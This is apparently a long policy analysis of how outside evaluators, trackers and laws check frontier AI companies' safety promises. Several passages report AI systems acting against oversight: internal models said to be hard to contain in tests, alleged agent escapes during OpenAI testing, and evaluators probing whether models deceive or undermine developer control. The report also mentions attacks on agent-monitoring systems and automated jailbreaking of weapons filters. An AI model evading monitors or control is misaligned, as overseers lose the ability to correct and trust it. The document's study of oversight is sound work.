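In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's team had started work. The team's six members have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment staff. Anthropic does not pay METR, which takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026).

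Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, and it can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes the terms.

The first results came out under broader redaction terms. For the November assessment, METR had to let Anthropic redact "any non-public information", which explains why so much of the evidence is missing. METR had begun that work in August, two months before the announcement, so an earlier agreement may explain the difference. The next report should show whether Anthropic redacts less under the narrower categories.

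METR's effort amounted to about two and a half full-time people, who held around fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Small teams can still find problems, as when one METR employee, in a separate exercise, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and discovered several new weaknesses.

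Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and METR's terms may not apply to them. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) summarises a Reuters investigation that found both companies had tried to control what evaluators could publish. Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports from new evaluators. An evaluator who needs approval to publish is closer to a consultant than an auditor, so readers should check the terms of each arrangement before relying on the result.

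### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The work under these agreements is narrower than METR's work at Anthropic.

| Assessor | Team and length | Question | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; "ongoing" access promised | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Similar to the company's own risk staff | No veto; redactions in narrow categories |
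| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Do models undermine their developer's control, and would anyone notice? | Selected models, training records and monitoring data | Redaction of confidential material; OpenAI must confirm what staff say |
| METR at OpenAI | Not stated | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model and records from that run | Redactions and delays possible |
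| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts | Redactions; nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not stated | What is happening inside models during training? | Model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings published |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must also approve the Transluce staff who take part. In return, Transluce may publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. If the two disagree, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the full, unredacted findings.

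The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters because the most capable models spend their first months inside the company, and Apollo is most worried about those models. If Transluce found that an unreleased model had deceived its testers, it could tell the committee but not the public.

Apollo agreed to the pilot only as a step towards something better. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits on its work essential. Apollo used that right when its head of research, Alex Meinke, told reporters that OpenAI was treating the job as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026)).

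That restriction would greatly weaken the conclusions. One claim Apollo is testing is that training did not encourage models to undermine their developer. Examining a single stage of training could disprove this claim but would do little to confirm it. Suppose OpenAI had trained in ten stages and one of them had rewarded deception. An evaluator who saw one stage at random would miss the problem nine times out of ten, and might be even more likely to miss it if OpenAI chose the stage. OpenAI has good reasons to limit access at first, since its models and training methods are valuable and it has never done this before. But if it does limit access, it should describe the result as a finding about one stage.

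Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and has plausibly met its obligations under the White House accord, but has not kept Altman's promise of employee-level access. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than the promise. Mowshowitz is right about this gap, though OpenAI may yet close it, since it intends to give Transluce broader access in early 2027. He is more doubtful about Goodfire, which looks to him like a contractor for OpenAI. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and was turned down. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it should not count as an independent check.

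The OpenAI pilots are too new to have produced reports. Apollo plans two, and its four months run into 2027.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, where regulators keep resident examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for the government, enter by legal right and can order a bank to change, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation and has no power to order changes. American bank examiners' reports are mostly confidential, while METR publishes its own. An embedded evaluator therefore has to rely on publicity, which makes the redaction rules more important than they are in a bank.

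Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and the two organisations are too close. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to step aside.

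He is right that Anthropic could end the arrangement. Amodei's public promise would make that embarrassing, but Anthropic could replace METR with a more lenient evaluator and still satisfy the White House accord, which does not name an evaluator. Gyges's point about social ties is harder to assess. Anthropic's rules exclude relatives, partners and housemates, but not friends or people who share an office building. The field is small, so a rule against friendships might exclude most of the people who understand the subject.

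Bank regulators' closeness to the banks they oversee has caused problems even without friendships. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why it had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis. He concluded that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks. Five years later, ProPublica and *This American Life* published secret recordings by a former examiner, Carmen Segarra, in which her colleagues seemed reluctant to confront Goldman Sachs. The New York Fed rejected her allegations.

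This can happen even to honest examiners, because they depend on the bank's staff for information, eat lunch with them and come to see problems as the staff do. The same could happen to six people who spend months at Anthropic, particularly if they already share its employees' beliefs about AI. METR's record so far is mixed evidence. It has agreed with Anthropic's main conclusions about risk, which could mean either that the risk was low or that METR had become too close to the company. But it has also published embarrassing details, such as how near Anthropic was to its threshold, which a captured evaluator would have had little reason to do.

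### Standards for evaluators

To limit capture, regulators move examiners between banks every few years, and American law makes senior examiners wait a year before they can work for a bank they examined. OpenAI has adopted at least part of this approach by including disclosure of conflicts and "cool off" periods in its protocols for its assessors.

Evaluators have begun to write their own standards. Transluce will describe the conditions of its pilot using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum on the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. If every evaluator did the same, readers could compare arrangements without piecing together the terms from several announcements.

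Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes what evaluators should do with their access. The developer would state specific safety claims, and the evaluator would try to verify or disprove each one and report publicly. Financial audits work similarly, in that managers prepare the accounts and an auditor gives an opinion on them. The method makes it harder for a company to answer a bad finding by redefining what it had promised. However, a company could choose easy claims and leave out the ones it was worried about, so the evaluator should be able to add claims.

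Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). Repeatability is the hardest of these to achieve inside a company, because a second team would need the same access. A company could let a different evaluator redo a few of the most important analyses each year.

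None of this protects an evaluator the company can dismiss. A commitment would be much stronger if it fixed the evaluator's term at, say, two years and required the approval of an independent body, such as Anthropic's trust, to end it early.

### What staff say

Employees know things that documents don't record, such as whether managers discouraged a test or whether colleagues believe the official risk estimate. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that he warned of human extinction and thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

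On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Axios also reported that these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Neither company's reply contradicted the employees. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

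These accounts mix facts, judgments and forecasts. Whether a model was hard to contain in a test is a matter of fact, and there should be logs of it. The claim that a culture is broken is a judgment, though Robinson was well placed to make it. Forecasts of extinction carry less weight, because working at a company does not give anyone special knowledge of the next ten years. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% but also judged current models low-risk. His assessment of current models is better evidence than his forecast, because he has worked with those models.

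Former and current employees both have biases. People who resign are unhappier than average and may want to justify leaving. Those who stay usually own shares, and both companies have been planning to list on the stock market, so they lose money if they frighten investors. Warnings from current employees therefore deserve extra weight.

The word "many" is also hard to interpret. If 40 people told a reporter that the models were unsafe, that might be 1% of a company with 4,000 employees or two-thirds of the 60 people who had tested the models. An embedded evaluator could find out which by running an anonymous survey and reporting the answers separately for staff who work directly on the strongest models.

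A reporter can also corroborate such accounts by finding several witnesses, as Kahn did for OpenAI's compute pledge. Documents, such as the company emails behind the New York Times report on OpenAI, are even better evidence. An evaluator could compare drafts of the reports Robinson worked on with the versions OpenAI published. Later events can also support an account. Six days after the Axios report, Anthropic postponed its next large training run. This fits the employees' account, although Anthropic may have planned the delay before the report appeared.

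Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. This protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. But if an employee told Apollo that a manager had hidden a test result, and Apollo could not establish this independently, OpenAI would have to confirm the accusation against itself before Apollo could publish it. Apollo may at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

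In October, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier AI companies. Mass resignations would get attention, but they would also leave evaluators and reporters with fewer people inside the companies to ask.

### Nobody inside is looking at jobs

No company appears to have asked an embedded evaluator to study its effect on employment. OpenAI's pilots concern alignment and safeguards. METR's assessment at Anthropic used figures on staffing and AI use to examine automation, but only of Anthropic's own research. Transluce's look at OpenAI's tests for manipulative behaviour comes closest to covering wider social disruption.

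An evaluator with access to Anthropic's sales records could test the company's claim that it helps customers do more with their existing staff. She could read the proposals it made to its 100 largest customers and count how many promised savings from cutting staff. To assess the company's effect on jobs, she would also need usage data for each occupation, the planned launch dates and prices of new products, and permission to interview account managers.

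Anthropic can redact customer data from METR's reports, so an economic evaluator would have to agree in advance that she could publish totals. A total such as "60 of the 100 proposals mentioned reducing headcount" reveals nothing about any particular bank.

An evaluator could test how well a company catches influence campaigns by running, say, 20 harmless mock campaigns through its models and counting how many its investigators noticed. If they caught five, the company's public count of real campaigns would probably be far too low. This test would resemble METR's attack on Anthropic's monitoring systems and would not have to take much longer.

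The work on jobs would need labour economists, whereas METR and Apollo mostly employ AI specialists. It would also take longer, because employers often replace staff over several years. In a six-week visit, the economists could establish what a company was selling but not what happened to the workers.

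## Tracking whether a promise is kept, changed or dropped

A score or an inspection describes a company at one moment, but many promises come due months or years after the company makes them. By then the company may have reworded the promise, moved the date or replaced the page where the promise appeared. Anyone who saves copies of the documents can track a promise, although some promises are impossible to judge without inside access.

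### Following one promise

1. **Save the dated text**, including any rule on how the company may change it. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company could always revise its policy, but that readers easily got the impression it had bound itself.
2. **List the testable parts.** One sentence may contain an action, a scope, a standard and a date, and the company can meet some of these and miss others.
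3. **Compare each new version with the saved one.** Software can mark every difference in seconds, including any the company did not announce.
4. **Match events against dates.** The relevant events are model launches, incidents and published reports.
5. **Ask the company** what it did and why, and keep its answer with the evidence.
6. **Record a verdict** for each part.

Suppose Alder, the invented company from the scoring example, promises to publish a report by 1 June on how its models affect jobs.

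| Verdict | What Alder did |
|---|---|
| Kept | Published the report on 28 May |
| Kept late | Published it on 20 June |
| Altered before it fell due | Announced on 10 May that the report would come out in December |
| Broken | Published nothing |
| Cannot be judged | Told a reporter that it had sent the report to "relevant stakeholders" |

If a report due on 1 June is still missing on 2 June, a tracker marks the promise "broken", and can change that to "kept late" if the report appears. Changing a promise before its deadline may be reasonable, but the tracker should still record the change, because a company that postpones every deadline in time will never break a promise.

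### Anthropic's roadmap goals

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap suits this method unusually well because Anthropic dates its goals, logs changes to them and archives the old wording in *Previous goals* (2026). Since these are goals rather than commitments, it is fairer to call an unmet one "missed" than "broken". The verdicts below rely on Anthropic's own account of what it did.

| Goal | First target | What happened | Verdict |
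|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Anthropic reported on 2 April that two had begun | Kept, possibly a day late |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April | Finished on 29 March | Kept |
| List what an extremely secure research system would need | 15 May | On 5 May, Anthropic moved the date to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" the goal | Altered before it fell due, then largely met |
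| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September | Built | Kept |
| Publish ambitious policy proposals | 1 July | Anthropic declared the goal met on 8 July | Kept, possibly a week late |
| Check that training and behaviour match Claude's published constitution | 1 October | Reworded in July, retired on 19 October | Partly missed |
| Find more jailbreaks than paid outsiders do | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October | Kept early, on Anthropic's word |

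Saved copies of a developer's commitments can help settle small disputes about them. In the May version of its roadmap, Anthropic (2026) gave the postponed target date as 15 September in one place and 30 September in another. It later said that 15 September was a typing error. The saved page supports this, because the entry announcing the change already gave 30 September.

When a commitment has several parts, each needs its own verdict. One example is Anthropic's goal about Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic kept the constitution public and tested its models against it. It also said it would "thoroughly red-team" its arguments that the models are safe, but later admitted that it had done this less extensively than it intended. It started a regular check of its training data but stopped because existing reviews were already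 catching everything the check found.

Stopping a useless check is sensible, but Anthropic labelled the goal "retired" 18 days after the target date, when part of it was already overdue. Anthropic's policy requires it to discuss missed goals in its next risk report, due by the end of February 2027. Anyone tracking the goal should check whether that report lists it as missed.

Some goals are almost impossible to miss because the developer can meet them by saying it will not do the work. After the data report, Anthropic promised to publish a new goal within six weeks or announce that it would not, and it then announced that it would not. In the current roadmap, Anthropic (2026) commits to publishing proposals on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 or explaining why it decided against it. Another goal, a proposal on how governments can support embedded evaluators, is due on 15 December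 2026 and has no such alternative.

### The evidence for one self-grade

The red-teaming goal had the most impressive result on the list. In February 2026, Anthropic set out to build a method of finding jailbreaks, the tricks that get past a model's safeguards. The method had to match or exceed "the current collective abilities of all of our bug bounty participants", the outsiders Anthropic pays for reporting flaws. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it would succeed, but finished 87 days early.

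Anthropic tested its automated system with eight questions from its bounties on each of three generations of the filters that block answers about biological weapons. In each of the 24 cases, it compared the system's result with the best human submission between 20 April and 11 September. The system's result was better in 23 cases and tied in the other. The system took one or two days, whereas the bounties had run for weeks or months.

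Luck is unlikely to explain this result. The 24 comparisons are not independent, because each question appears three times, but the system came out ahead on all eight questions. If it were only as good as the best human, it would do so only about once in 256 attempts.

The result fits most of the goal's wording, with two gaps. First, the goal covered filters for both chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic reports testing only the biological weapons filters. Second, the goal concerned what the participants could do together. The best submission on each question is a reasonable measure of that, but participants may each find a different jailbreak, and fixing the best one leaves the others open. Anthropic judged its findings "more substantial in aggregate" but didn't publish how many distinct jailbreaks each side found.

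Hardly any outside evidence supports the grade. Anthropic chose the questions, ran the system and judged the result. No outside reviewer appears to have published a check. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026 concerned sabotage and automated research. Anthropic plans a longer account, which would help but would not be independent evidence.

An evaluator could check the central claim in a few days. Anthropic would supply the 24 pairs of results in random order, without saying which came from the machine, and the evaluator would rank them. The evaluator would have to do this inside the company, because a successful attack may contain real information about weapons.

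### Clarification and weakening

Companies often describe their edits as clarifications. One way to test this is to check whether the new text allows anything that would have broken the old one. If it does, the edit weakens the promise, even if the reasons for it are good. If the new text forbids something the old one allowed, the edit strengthens the promise. An edit that does neither is a clarification.

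| Anthropic's edit | Its description | What the edit newly permits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026: it may pause even when no rule requires it | Clarification | Nothing | Clarification |
| April 2026: a doubling of AI progress means capabilities, not researchers' productivity | Clarification | Nothing, or carrying on after productivity doubles, depending on how one read the old text | Unclear |
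| April 2026: its trust may demand an outside review of a risk report | New power for the trust | Nothing, and it forbids a refusal | Strengthening |
| July 2026: the deadline for publishing a new constitution runs from a model's deployment | Clarification | Publishing later | Weakening |
| May 2025: one security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Minor revision | Leaving out protection against them | Weakening |

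The July edit can give Anthropic months longer to publish a change to its constitution. Suppose Anthropic changes the constitution internally on 1 March and first deploys a model trained on the revised version on 1 June. The old wording gave it 90 days from "relevant internal updates", so it would have had to publish by 30 May. Under the new wording, it has until 30 August. Anthropic may always have meant this, but readers could not have known it from the old wording.

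In May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its standard covered, eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic argued that attackers were more likely to use a jailbreak than to steal the model, and that few employees could manage a theft. That may be right, but the timing makes the edit more significant because it raises the question of whether Anthropic could have met the old standard.

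A single edit can both clarify a commitment and weaken it. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed several shortfalls, including a round of safety tests finished three days after the three-month deadline. The next version clarified when the interval began and ended, but also doubled it to six months. Anthropic's reason was that rushing makes the tests worse. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, since outsiders would probably never have noticed a three-day delay. Still, the record should show that Anthropic missed the deadline and then extended it.

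Change logs do not replace a word-by-word comparison. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of several smaller revisions, but its list of versions includes none for 2.0 or 3.0, the two largest rewrites, where readers most need them. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in version 3.0.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for an imaginary developer, sets its August and November 2025 versions side by side. It marks which passages came from the EU's Code of Practice, which from California's law and which from neither. Anyone could mark a real company's framework in the same way to see which promises the company could drop without breaking a law.

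The August passage on identifying risks listed economic security and the concentration of power among its examples, but the November passage has only the general categories, such as "society as a whole". By the test above, this edit does not weaken the commitment, because the general categories still cover both examples. But staff working through a list are less likely to study a danger that is no longer on it.

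### Three companies and their answers

xAI kept its promise to publish a safety framework, but six months late. It was one of the companies that committed at Seoul to publish one by February 2025. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a post by Gallagher for the watchdog group the Midas Project, reports that xAI published a draft that month consisting largely of placeholders, and a fuller version in August.

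The August framework set an unusually clear rule that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its beliefs under pressure. A week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said the rule did not apply to a model built for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a greater danger in models that act on their own, as coding models do. Unless the framework contained an exception for coding models, the promise counts as broken, because a company should write down any exception before it needs it.

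**Google**'s framework calls for new safety evaluations after a "material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini, that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked for new evaluations, a spokesperson said that the older model's evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run additional ones, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the release, Google published a safety document for a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had been running on this model from the start.

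If Google ran the extra tests before launch, it kept its promise to evaluate the model. Nobody outside Google can tell without the test dates, so the verdict is "cannot be judged". The changed answer is a reason for doubt, but it does not prove that Google skipped the tests.

OpenAI has faced two complaints from the Midas Project under California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. The first concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, though the company noted in its safety document, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it had no definitive evidence the model reached that level. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

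OpenAI responded that it was "confident" it had complied, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It called the wording of its framework ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. Its tests and its internal advisory group had found that this model could not, but OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure that ability. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and found no ambiguity.

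The critics have the better argument about procedure. OpenAI published its reading of the rule in the same document that announced the model, so it decided what its promise meant on the day the promise applied, when it could have amended the framework a week earlier. Whether it broke the promise depends on wording that a court might have to interpret.

The second complaint is simpler and concerns the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's document for regulators. Under the framework, each new model is to receive a risk tier in areas such as cyberattacks and loss of control, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The Midas Project found no tiers in the safety documents for three releases between June and September, including GPT-6 Astra.

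OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied, pointing to its published test results and its older Preparedness Framework. This does not really answer the complaint, because that framework does not treat loss of control as one of its main categories.

OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but outsiders cannot tell. Senate Bill 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. If the published documents contain nothing on loss of control, as the Midas Project says, OpenAI appears to have broken that requirement. OpenAI could largely resolve the matter by publishing the tiers for the three models and the dates it assigned them.

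### When a promise gains legal force

A voluntary promise can become enforceable, mainly through a law that requires the company to keep it or a court ruling that it misled people.

| Law | In force | Main duties for the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework and follow it; report such incidents within 72 hours |
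| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks; following the Code of Practice is one way to show this |

The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require such audits. The requirement is important because in California and New York, the main evidence of a company's compliance still comes from the company itself.

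Fines under the American laws are small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation, according to a summary by The Paypers. The European Union can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could therefore be fined up to $600 million. An American fine would hurt a developer mainly through the publicity and the risk of further cases.

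These laws bind a company to the text it has published, but the company can still change that text to lower a standard and then comply with the lower one. California requires a developer that makes a material change to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days, which gives trackers an official record of material changes.

A company can also keep its strictest promises out of the legal document. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with Senate Bill 53 just before the law took effect. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic says it wants its voluntary policy to stay focused on its most central measures rather than cover every legal duty.

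This separation has some merit, because a company that risked a fine for every missed goal would set easy goals, and Anthropic's roadmap would probably be much shorter. Gallagher reports a similar argument from the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thinks lawmakers should not set technical standards while the technology is changing so fast. But the separation also lets the company decide which promises the state can enforce. Gallagher prefers the system used in accounting, where an expert body writes the standards, a government agency oversees that body, and companies cannot choose their own rules.

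Only California's attorney general can seek the penalties in Senate Bill 53, so the Midas Project can complain but cannot sue under it. In August 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the breach at Hugging Face. OpenAI then asked California to expand the law's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*), and in late September Bonta served the company with a subpoena (California Attorney General, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*).

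California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November under older state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models in secure environments under constant oversight, while it was breaking its own internal policies and missing signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court.

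If the state wins on the misleading statements, a company could face penalties for a misleading blog post about careful testing, even if neither Senate Bill 53 nor any other safety law required the testing. California's unfair-practices law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and a court may count each customer misled as a separate violation. If it did, misleading 100,000 customers could bring penalties of up to $250 million. The danger is that lawyers will respond by advising companies to promise less, or to replace "we monitor" with "we aim to monitor".

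On 12 November, a few days before Bonta's suit, non-profits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal reported that they also rely on California's unfair-practices laws and cite statements by the companies' own leaders about the threat to humanity. They want to block further development of the most advanced models, so the case is less about whether a company kept a particular promise. The suit may still make executives more careful about describing dangers in public, which would be a loss for everyone who relies on those descriptions.

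The state laws may not last. Gallagher notes that in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks. If Congress agreed, promises that became enforceable in January 2026 could become voluntary again.

### Promises with little law behind them

Most of these duties concern catastrophic risk, so they do very little to support a promise about jobs. If a developer promised the 90 days' notice suggested earlier and then gave none, it would not have broken Senate Bill 53. A court might find the promise misleading if the company never meant to keep it, but it would be much harder to bring a case against a company that changed its mind.

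Regulators can enforce only some promises about wider disruption. The EU Code covers harmful manipulation, so a European regulator could act if a signatory ignored that risk. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military applications of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Such a reversal could affect the balance of power more than many of the edits described above, but none of the laws in the table required the companies to keep their bans.

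A developer can make its promise about jobs binding with an ordinary contract. It could agree with a federation of unions to give the 90 days' notice and to pay $10 million into a retraining fund each time it fails to do so. The unions could then enforce the promise themselves, without waiting for an attorney general or proving that the product eliminated any jobs. The company could change the terms only with the unions' consent.
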